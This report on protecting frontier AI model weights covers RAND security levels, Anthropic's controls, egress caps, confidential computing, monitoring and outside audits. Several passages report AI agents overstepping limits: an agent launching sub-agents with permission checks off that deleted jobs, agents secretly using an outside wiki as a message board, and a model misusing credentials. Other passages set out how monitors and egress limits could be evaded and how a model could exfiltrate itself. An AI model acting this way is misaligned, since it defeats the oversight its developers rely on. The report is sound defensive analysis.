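A single rating also doesn't show where the weakness is. RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap in the defences against another. A company might protect its main store of weights at SL4 but keep an old copy on a research server at SL2, and a thief would take the copy.

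### Whether the top levels are worth their cost

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that leading American developers are so insecure that they should not push the frontier further until they can withstand an attack by a state. The usual reason for racing ahead is to keep a lead over China, and a developer could use that lead for safety work. If China stole an automated AI researcher, the lead would vanish just when it was most valuable. Harjas cites a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, in which the security start-up Hacktron took control of two employee accounts. A good design keeps employee accounts well separated from the weights, but stolen credentials are a common first step in an attack, and an intelligence service has far more resources than a start-up.

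Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, argues against another kind of pessimism, the belief that nobody can protect AI systems from a determined state or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage accepts that the companies' current efforts will not stop sophisticated state attackers. He and Harjas therefore largely agree on the current situation, but Harjas would hold back the models until security catches up, whereas Brundage concentrates on making strong security cheap enough to use.

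Brundage argues for protecting the weights and accepting that some other secrets will leak, because a huge file that almost no one needs to read is easier to contain than an idea. Brundage compares the weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Owners routinely protect these keys, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

The comparison with keys is helpful but understates the difficulty. A company can keep its most important key in a vault and use it a few times a year, but the weights of a popular model have to be in the memory of thousands of chips at all hours to answer requests from strangers. Brundage recognises this and proposes a vault that lets only approved kinds of traffic in and out, built on chips that keep the weights encrypted outside the processor. By Brundage's account, such chips could not yet handle full-sized models, and the SL5 draft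 still found gaps a year later. Brundage makes a good case that the problem is solvable in principle, but nobody has yet shown that a developer can solve it while serving millions of customers.

The larger drawback is lost speed. According to Rosen, as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow model development. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some thought that weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

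Brundage points out that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that halved its pace for security would soon fall behind, and many of its researchers might leave. Requiring everyone to have a security clearance is also unrealistic because so many of the researchers are foreign citizens. These are strong arguments against expecting one company to reach SL4 or SL5 alone, but they are much weaker against a requirement for every leading developer, which would remove most of the penalty for going first, at least among companies under the same government.

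Two former officials and several commentators have drawn that conclusion. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies should have to do much more, and Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. Brundage also wants public funding for research that every developer could use, such as secure chip features and well-documented designs for letting staff work with a model without access to its file.

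RAND's advice on sequence seems sound whichever side is right about SL5. A developer should generally complete one level before spending heavily on the next, because a neglected basic control can undo an expensive advanced one, but anything that takes years to prepare has to start in parallel. Based on the December evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI should close their remaining SL3 gaps now while they order the buildings and chips for SL4 and SL5. Ordering them early would keep the highest levels available without committing either company to the full loss of speed today.

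### A scale made for human attackers

Every grade on RAND's scale describes human attackers with a budget, so an AI model does not fit the scale easily. On the scale, an attacker's abilities rise together, so one who can find unknown software flaws can also bribe a technician or plant a device. A model with inside access would be strong in some of the nine categories of attack but almost incapable in others.

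A model's strengths are in software, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used several of the methods on RAND's list. The SL5 draft assumes that top-priority state operations use access built up over decades, whereas a model gets its access on the day its developer starts using it internally.

Physical attacks are different because a model can't pick a lock or carry a drive past a guard unless it finds a person or a robot to do it. Persuasion falls somewhere in between. After the AI Security Institute's August incident, rule-makers shouldn't assume that a model would have no human help.

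SL3 is therefore a reasonable minimum for a developer whose models have access to internal systems, since RAND already sets that level for protection against human insiders. A model as capable as the July agents may also call for measures from SL4 against attacks through software. Shielding a building against radio eavesdropping would add little protection against such a model unless it had an accomplice outside with a receiver.

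Although Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insiders, their first draft has no measures specific to such models. They expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against models. That is plausible for isolated networks and caps on outgoing data, but doubtful for the personnel rules, since no company can vet a model as it would an employee. The rule that two people must approve a critical operation would also fail if a company let AI agents give the approvals, because both agents could be copies of the same model.

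The draft does make one useful separation, between a model's weights and the experiments the model conducts. The weights have to be inside an enclave for the model to run, but the experiments take place in confined environments outside it. A model that seized control of its experimental machine would still have to break into the enclave to reach its own weights.

Developers can test how well a model can steal weights, which they cannot do with foreign spies. Before giving a model internal access, a developer could place it in a replica of the company's network and instruct it to copy out a dummy weights file. If the model succeeded, it would need less access or the network would need stronger defences. Failure would be only weak evidence that the defences are adequate, since the model might do better with more time or more copies. The developer would also have to repeat the test for each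 new model.

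## Choosing controls and seeing which threat each one stops

Most controls that protect weights come from ordinary computer security, where the attacker is a person. Some work just as well when the attacker is a model, while others do almost nothing. Anthropic is a useful example because it publishes a list of its controls and relies on the same ones against thieves and its own models.

### Weight security inside a safety argument

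Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, covers only harm that results largely from the model's own actions. It leaves out cases in which people's deliberate misconduct plays the central part, yet it has an appendix on protecting the weights from theft. The appendix belongs there because self-exfiltration is one of the eight routes to serious harm that the company considers. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained the reasoning, which amounts to a short formula:

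chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Anthropic uses training and testing to keep the first number low, and monitoring and security to keep the second low. It counts weight security among its "blocking interventions", along with sandboxes and AI-assisted code review. Weight security is a safety control because Anthropic's case for the model's safety partly depends on it.

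But Anthropic designed these controls with people in mind. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company describes a programme to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It lists ten controls:

- Egress limits slow the transfer of very large files out of sensitive environments.
- A second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights.
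- Employees' devices run only software that the company has approved in advance.
- Staff log in with physical security keys.
- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter.
- Cloud accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour.
- Barriers within the network separate more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones.
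- A central system collects logs and flags unusual patterns.
- Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network location, even when the credentials are valid.

Anthropic published the same ten in August. According to the blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of control Anthropic has, but not how complete each one is.

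### How long the file takes to leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the servers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that most secrets worth stealing, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are small, whereas model weights are enormous. A low enough cap could therefore protect the weights even if an intruder had complete control of the servers, as long as the cap is enforced outside those servers. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it still holds if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

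The time a thief needs follows from one division:

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ permitted rate in bits per second

A hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. The last column of the table shows what happens if the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size.

| Permitted rate | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (125 gigabytes) |
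|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |

Compression on this scale is realistic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports reductions of well over 16 times with little loss of quality. Earlier work, which aimed to make models run efficiently, had reached about four times. A thief can compress further because the stolen file doesn't have to run efficiently while compressed. Weights that the developer already stores compactly would shrink less, but the developer should still calculate its cap from the smallest useful version of the file.

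At one megabit per second, the slowest rate in the table, stealing the weights would take 185 days, but compression cuts that to less than 12. In July 2026, agents were back on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI received the alert that led to its full response. A developer that took that long to notice a theft would have less than a day left to stop it.

### A cap that has to let the answers out

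A cap can't be lower than the amount of data that legitimately needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues write that the weights have to be much larger than the outputs crossing the boundary for a cap to work, and that otherwise the developer needs other controls. A popular chatbot is unlikely to meet this condition if one cap covers the whole service.

The blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day, and that a frontier model is also about one terabyte. If so, a cap just high enough for customer traffic would let a thief take the whole model in a day. The 2-terabyte model in the example above would take two days, or three hours after sixteenfold compression. The traffic figure is a guess, scaled up from a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A commenter on the post put both a single data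 centre's daily output and a model's size at 1–10 terabytes, which leads to much the same conclusion.

These are worst cases, because a thief who used the entire cap would crowd out every customer's answers and draw complaints within minutes. To stay hidden, the thief would have to use a small share of the traffic. At 5% of one terabyte a day, taking the 2-terabyte file would require 40 days. Monitoring and the cap therefore depend on each other, like the guards and barriers at a nuclear plant.

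A developer can lower the cap by compressing its legitimate output. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to do this. In the simplest, computers on both sides of the boundary run the same small model, which predicts each next word of the answer. The sender transmits only the information needed to recover the actual words, and a word the small model expected takes very few bits. This reduced real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and to 9% when the small model was further trained on the subject. By the blog post's arithmetic, the one day of protection becomes about five days at 18% and ten at 9%.

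Asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible brought mathematics and coding answers down to about 3%, though the customer no longer gets the original wording. Rinberg and colleagues also tried a method similar to the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, the large model replies to each with a single bit, and the small model revises its draft. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one could solve, this fixed 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder tests.

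The small model achieved much of that improvement without the large model. On a set of school mathematics problems, it fixed 19% of the failed problems by answering its own questions, compared with 23% when the large model answered them. On a set of competition problems, it did better alone, fixing 11% compared with 7%. The method is also unreliable, so a developer couldn't yet base a cap on it. Ordinary compression has a smaller effect, but a developer could adopt it now.

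The more immediate solution is to cap the data leaving smaller parts of the system. A research network with no outside customers needs to send out much less data than a public chatbot, so its cap can be far lower. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output further by removing a model's reasoning text and combining experimental results before they leave the network. If a model runs in several data centres, each needs a cap, and the developer has to add up what leaves all of them. That will get harder as companies rent more sites. In August, Anthropic warned that new computing capacity was coming from providers with uneven security, according to the blog analysis.

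Egress limits protect only large files, so they do little to protect the small private add-on that some organisations use to adapt a free public model to their work. In the blog post's example, the add-on is 100 megabytes and the office sends out one gigabyte a day, so a cap at the normal level of traffic would protect the add-on for only 2.4 hours.

An intruder might also hide stolen data inside answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that repeats some of the model's work to check whether the model would really have given those answers. This detects leaks but prevents them only if the developer holds each answer back until it passes. The follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), lets a developer check after every response, indefinitely, while keeping the total chance of a false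 alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, the method caught the cruder hidden messages quickly but missed some very slow ones over 250 responses. Leaks that slow might take too long to carry a whole model, but they could still carry a small secret such as an encryption key.

### Approvals, keys and approved software

The other controls on Anthropic's list mostly restrict who may do what. With two-party approval, one stolen account or one disloyal employee is not enough to reach the weights. The SL5 draft requires at least one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. It also calls for cryptography to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a secret between the approvers so that neither can act alone.

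Approval works only if the approver pays attention. In February Anthropic reported that employees usually see unusual commands from its coding agents before those commands run. It considered this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command people check is harmless. Most users also let code changes and simple commands through automatically. Requests to copy weights should be much rarer than coding commands, which makes careful review more realistic. A developer could lose that advantage if it lets agents submit such requests all day.

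A hardware key protects the login. It holds a secret that never leaves the device and gives a valid reply only to the genuine website, so an employee who falls for a fake login page can't give an attacker what they need to log in. After login, device checks and network restrictions stop a thief from using a stolen login token on a computer somewhere else. Together, these controls make it hard for an outsider to get in, but they do much less against an insider, who already has a key and an approved laptop.

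Like the insider, an AI agent often passes every check, because it works in a session that an employee has already opened, on an approved device and from an approved location. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did use credentials in ways the user had not intended, though very rarely. Developers can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own identity with a short list of permissions, instead of letting it borrow an employee's. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank areas of work, and permission systems for AI agents came third in importance.

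Allowlisting, which means running only approved programs, stops different threats depending on where the developer applies it. Anthropic's list mentions it for employees' devices, where it mainly blocks malware. The SL5 draft applies it to the machines that hold the weights. Engineers could not write and run code interactively on those machines, and every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it ran. That would restrict a human insider or a model much more than allowlisting on employees' devices does.

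An allowlist still shows only that someone approved a program, which a model may have written. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's production software. If that includes the programs that enforce the egress limit or record approvals, a misaligned model could weaken the controls through the code it writes, without attacking them. In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. That restriction is sensible, but it should also cover the code behind those controls. People who understand that code should review every change to it, without relying on the same model to check whether the change is safe.

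Network segmentation limits the damage when one of these controls fails, because an intruder who takes over a less sensitive system still has to break through another boundary to go further. Segmentation works against outsiders, insiders and models if they don't hold credentials for the next segment. The agents in July 2026 showed how one shared service can connect areas that were supposed to be separate, so a developer has to look for such services as well as direct connections.

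### Keeping the weights unreadable while the model runs

Since a model needs decrypted weights to run, *confidential computing* narrows the places where they exist. The processor keeps them in a protected area that other software on the machine can't read, even software with administrator control. In outline, a system that follows the SL5 draft would work like this:

1. The weights arrive at the chip in encrypted form.
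2. The chip measures the software it has started and signs the result with a key that only the hardware can use. This proof is called *attestation*.
3. A separate service checks the proof and releases the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and the software is an approved version.
4. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts any sensitive data again before the rest of the computer can touch it.

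Large models run on many chips at once, so the draft also requires encryption on the links between them. It also calls for chips that resist physical tampering, because the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere during the computation.

This removes much of what an outside thief would gain by breaking into a server. It is also one of the few technical controls that work against powerful insiders, including administrators and a cloud company's staff. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how to build a service of this kind to protect customers' data, the model's weights, or both. Its list of components includes the environment where engineers develop and build the protected software. An insider who could change that software, or who controlled the decryption keys, would be much more dangerous than an ordinary administrator.

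The same applies to a model. Computing with its weights does not let it read them out as a file. To copy them, an agent would have to run commands on a machine that can reach them, much as a human intruder would. Confidential computing can block that, as long as the model does not control the keys or the approved software. But Thiergart and colleagues note that current chips cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations into a harmful one. They consider it promising to have the chip check the whole sequence of operations, or allow only a few larger operations whose combinations the developer has verified.

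The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. They ranked the *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant device built to protect the weights, eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and they acknowledge that some of their recommendations could bring it business. This potential conflict of interest matters more for their advice on testing and audits than for these two rankings. A high ranking shows only that experts want the technology. Neither kind of hardware is ready to protect the largest models against a state.

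### Vetting people and watching models

Staff vetting checks for signs that a person might steal or give in to pressure. It helps against insiders and against an outside intelligence service that tries to place its own recruit in the company. Vetting isn't enough on its own, because someone may be honest when hired and come under pressure later. The SL5 draft combines it with continued monitoring and rules about physical access. Only the most trusted staff could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

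A developer can learn little about a model from any of this. The control catalogue behind the SL5 draft notes that people often show warning signs, such as growing resentment or conflicts with colleagues, before some kinds of insider crime. The nearest equivalent for a model is an alignment assessment, in which researchers examine its training and test how it behaves. A developer should require one before giving a model internal access, as it would require a background check on a new engineer. However, a model might recognise that it is being tested, and a single weakness could affect every copy at once.

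Monitoring can cover both people and models, but agents produce far more activity than people can read. In February Anthropic described how it handled this volume for its coding tool. For more than 90% of employees, another AI model examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands, along with the steps that led to them. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

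In a pilot test, the first of these models caught 91% of 187 subtle simulated attacks. It also caught all 37 attacks in a simpler set and 98% of another 46. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic did not test the filter that followed, which might have discarded some real attacks along with the false alarms.

By August, according to the blog analysis, Anthropic was checking 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The more harmful actions there are, the more likely the monitor is to examine at least one. If it picks actions at random, the chance of examining at least one of ten harmful actions is 94% when it checks a quarter of all actions and 2% when it checks 0.2%. Reading the earlier steps of a task as well improves these odds, but the monitor can examine an action without recognising that it is harmful.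 The analysis also says that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk estimate all occurred on the kind of traffic with 0.2% coverage.

To stop a theft of weights, the check also has to finish before the copy has left. Slower checks are still useful for spotting preparations, such as repeated attempts to get into a restricted system.

### Which threat each control stops

The ratings below are judgements about how much each control would help a developer that had installed it properly.

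| Control | Outside thief | Human insider | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Strong for large files if the cap is low | Strong on the network, none against a drive carried out of the building | Strong for large files if the cap is low |
| Two-party approval | Strong against a single stolen account | Strong unless two people collude | Moderate, and only if attentive people give the approval |
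| Approved software only | Strong against malware | Moderate, stronger on the machines that hold the weights | Weak if the model writes the approved software |
| Hardware keys and approved devices | Strong against stolen passwords | Weak | Weak if the agent works in an employee's session |
| Network segmentation | Strong | Moderate, depending on the person's access | Strong if the agent has no credentials for other segments |
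| Encryption and confidential computing | Strong, except against physical attacks on the chips | Strong, except against those who control the keys or approved software | Strong if the model controls neither |
| Staff vetting | Some help against planted recruits | Moderate | Almost none |
| Monitoring | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, depending on coverage and speed |

The conditions in the last column arise because almost every control becomes weaker against a model once the model writes the control's code, holds its credentials or approves its requests. Developers can avoid giving models these roles, but that conflicts with the commercial reason for using agents, which is to hand over as much work as possible. An agent with access to the systems that process weights would also fit Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, so it would fall outside the programme meant to help contain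 it.

A developer with a limited budget should start with low limits on outbound data from each store of weights, proper segmentation, and control of the encryption keys, because these help against both thieves and the models themselves. It should also fund both vetting, which guards against people, and agent permissions, which guard against models, because neither can replace the other.

### A guarded model at work inside the company

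Even if all these controls work and the weights never leave, the model can still do harm through the work it does for its developer. Of the eight routes to harm in the *Sabotage Risk Report*, only self-exfiltration requires the weights to get out. The others include undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the data that will train future models and setting up an unauthorised copy of the model on the company's own machines. An egress limit would not stop any of these four.

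Developers already use their strongest models in this way. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said its staff were "heavily" using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, for coding, data generation and agentic work. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

An incident at Anthropic, described in the blog analysis, shows how this can go wrong without any theft. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI, so staff learned of the problem from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely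 have blocked the agents from skipping the checks.

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies doubted their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was growing dangerously fast. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

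Anthropic is right about this. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, and makes a low egress limit easier to set because no customers are waiting for answers. But it also concentrates the model's work among the developer's code, training data and security systems, where a misaligned model could do the most damage. Anthropic's case for the safety of Opus 4.6 relied partly on wide use of earlier, similar models, which would probably have revealed consistent bad behaviour. A developer that never releases its strongest models will have less of that evidence when it assesses the next one.

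Rules for weight security should apply from the time a developer first uses a model internally, since a thief could take the weights long before any release. Internal use should also have its own rules on which systems the model may change, who reviews its work and how much of its activity the developer records. Without them, a developer could meet every requirement for guarding the weights and still let the model rewrite the software that guards them.

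## Checking that the protection works

Anthropic's published list of controls includes an egress limit, but an outsider can't tell from the list whether the limit works in every data centre or who has permission to raise it. There are five main ways to find out, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
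| Company statement | Only what the company publishes | What the company claims, and can later answer for | Whether the claim is true or complete |
| Document review | Unpublished reports and answers from staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Whether the machines match the documents |
| Technical audit | Settings, logs and the engineers who run the systems | Whether the controls exist and work on the day | Whether an inventive attacker could get around them |
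| Attack exercise | Permission to attack, sometimes with a starting point inside | That at least one way in exists | How many others exist |
| Standing inspectors | Lasting access to systems, staff and records | Whether protection holds up as models and systems change | Whatever staff conceal or the inspectors' terms exclude |

### What companies leave out

Customers, journalists and courts can hold a company to its published claims, but the company decides what those claims include. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from staff discussions. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), executives told employees that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI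 builds and stores its AI, but anyone judging how well the company guarded its weights would have wanted to know about the break-in.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported a more recent case, in which OpenAI's agents used an outside website as a message board and the company kept quiet about it for weeks. A rule against false statements would probably not have caught either omission.

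### Reading the unpublished version

A document reviewer sees some of what the company left out of its public report. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, the company shared unredacted internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

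Those reviews were about the risks from Anthropic's models, but the same method would help with weight security. A reviewer who had read the caveats Anthropic redacted from its list of controls in August could tell the public whether they were serious without revealing them.

The reviewer still depends on what the company has written down and on the honesty of its staff. Documents also tend to describe a network as its designers intended it to work. On paper, for example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had no direct access to the internet. Anthropic makes a similar objection to RAND's ratings of its security.

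### Technical audits and levels of assurance

An auditor can test the documented protections without reading the weights. For example, the auditor might trace each recorded read of the weight file in the past month to an approval, try to log in from an unapproved laptop, and send dummy data out of the network to see whether the egress limit stops it.

Anyone relying on an audit also needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to express this. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

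- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice in AI when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
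- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

A RAND security level describes the attacker that the defences should stop, whereas an assurance level describes how confident an outsider can be that they would. The two can vary independently, so a company could have SL4 defences that no outsider has examined. If a rule required SL3 but no particular level of assurance, a company might satisfy it just by announcing that it meets SL3.

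Brundage and colleagues count model theft among the risks that auditors should cover, along with misuse, unintended AI behaviour and wider social harms. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI companies and could gain influence from the proposal, so the amount of auditing they recommend deserves careful scrutiny. But AAL-2 seems a sensible minimum for weight security at the leading developers, because a check that relies mainly on information from the company could miss whatever the company chooses not to disclose.

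### Six days at OpenAI

After the July attack, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days. METR and Redwood describe in detail in their report what limited them.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the parties agreed on seven questions about how the agents had behaved and reasoned. The effectiveness of OpenAI's protections, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope.

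The investigators had to ask OpenAI for records because they could not retrieve them from its systems directly. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators revised their report significantly after each return visit. By the end, they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

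The investigators could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done, but could not test what it would do in a different situation.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and often adopting the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A security auditor with millions of log entries to read would face the same problem. An open-weight model from another developer, running on machines the auditor controls, would be safer if it were capable enough.

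OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, so the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the credits, but it acknowledges that its investigators knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

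For weight security, the narrow scope mattered more than the lack of time. Even sixty days on the same seven questions would not have shown whether the agents could have reached OpenAI's weights.

### In through the help forum

While OpenAI was still dealing with that attack, three people from the security start-up Hacktron broke into its systems from outside. The break-in began on 23 July, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), and became public in September 2026. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates it a month earlier, but other reports agree on July.

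Hacktron started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software called Discourse. Discourse used an image-processing tool with a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the forum's server with a specially prepared image. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. From the server, the researchers collected login tokens from active members, some of whom were OpenAI employees. A separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-on system meant the tokens also gave access to the members' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

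One employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's main private code repository. To prove that they had reached it, the researchers had Codex open a harmless *pull request* (a proposed code change), then stopped. They had gone from a first look to internal access in less than 72 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

*三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that the repository holds many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but no model weights, according to people familiar with it. OpenAI's own review found that the researchers had read a limited amount of code and information about the repository. The break-in was therefore neither a theft of weights nor an attempt at one, but it could still have helped a thief, because source code may show where a company keeps its weights and how it guards them. A thief could also have proposed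 a change that quietly weakened one of those defences, although someone would normally have to approve it.

OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it and later paid the team $6,500 under its *bug bounty*, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The programme did not cover the forum software, and OpenAI said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". If the researchers had kept to the programme's scope, they might never have found this route. Spies and criminals ignore such limits, so tests of weight protection should include suppliers' software wherever the suppliers agree.

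Hacktron was right to stop once it could reach sensitive material, but the stopping rule meant that nobody learned whether the same accounts could have led to the weights. A developer could find out by commissioning another exercise in which testers start with a stolen employee account and try to reach a dummy file stored alongside the weights.

A failed exercise proves much less than a successful one. If n independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence:

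chance of success per attempt ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If testers try to steal the weights ten times and fail each time, the chance that another attempt succeeds could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 straight failures to lower that limit to 5%, and few developers will pay for that many exercises. Even then, the limit applies only to attackers like the testers.

### Assessors who stay

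Audits and exercises show what a system is like on the day of the test, but AI developers change their systems constantly. A standing inspector can compare this month's network with last month's and notice when a temporary exception has become permanent.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

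OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

Anthropic's terms for METR look better suited to finding unexpected problems, because people with an employee's access can follow up anything odd they notice. An agreed scope makes that harder, as the August investigation showed. Anthropic's right to redact also sounds narrower than OpenAI's, since a company could reasonably call almost everything about its weight security confidential. On the other hand, OpenAI has four assessors, so one organisation's relationship with the company is less likely to determine what the public learns.

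Both companies have good reason to want some control over publication while a flaw is unrepaired. But an outsider judging the company's security mostly needs to know that a serious flaw existed and how long it lasted. An agreement could let the company permanently remove the technical details and delay publishing the rest until it has fixed the flaw, up to a fixed time limit.

### Invited reviewers and compulsory inspectors

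Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let their assessors in. In this respect the new arrangements are closer to the IAEA's peer reviews of physical protection than to bank examinations, which rely on a regulator's legal powers. A state asks for a mission from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service. Experts from other countries then compare the state's rules, and often the protection at particular sites, with the Convention and the IAEA's guidance. The state receives a confidential report with recommendations and decides whether to publish it.

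By contrast, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has already agreed to compulsory inspections, and the IAEA reports its own conclusions to its member states. A state breaks no promise by never inviting a peer review, but if it shuts out safeguards inspectors, it gives other states reason to suspect it.

An invited review encourages frankness because a host is more willing to point out its weaknesses to an adviser than to someone who might publish them or impose a penalty. But the hosts with the most to hide are probably the least likely to invite a review. Outside testing of AI models began with the same problem. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote that, without a government mandate, each laboratory could decide whether to arrange tests with outsiders.

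National regulators, not the IAEA, run compulsory checks on physical protection. The NRC, for example, stages mock armed attacks on American nuclear power plants. Checks on weight security could involve compulsory visits and public conclusions, as in nuclear safeguards, but keep the details confidential, as in a peer review.

### Every assessor is a possible way in

Safety assessors want as much access to a model as possible, which may include questioning it without its deployment safeguards, reading its reasoning, retraining it to find out what a thief could do with it, or recording its internal activity as it runs. This conflicts with the security team's aim of limiting that access to as few people as possible. Assessors also use their own offices, laptops and passwords, which the developer does not control.

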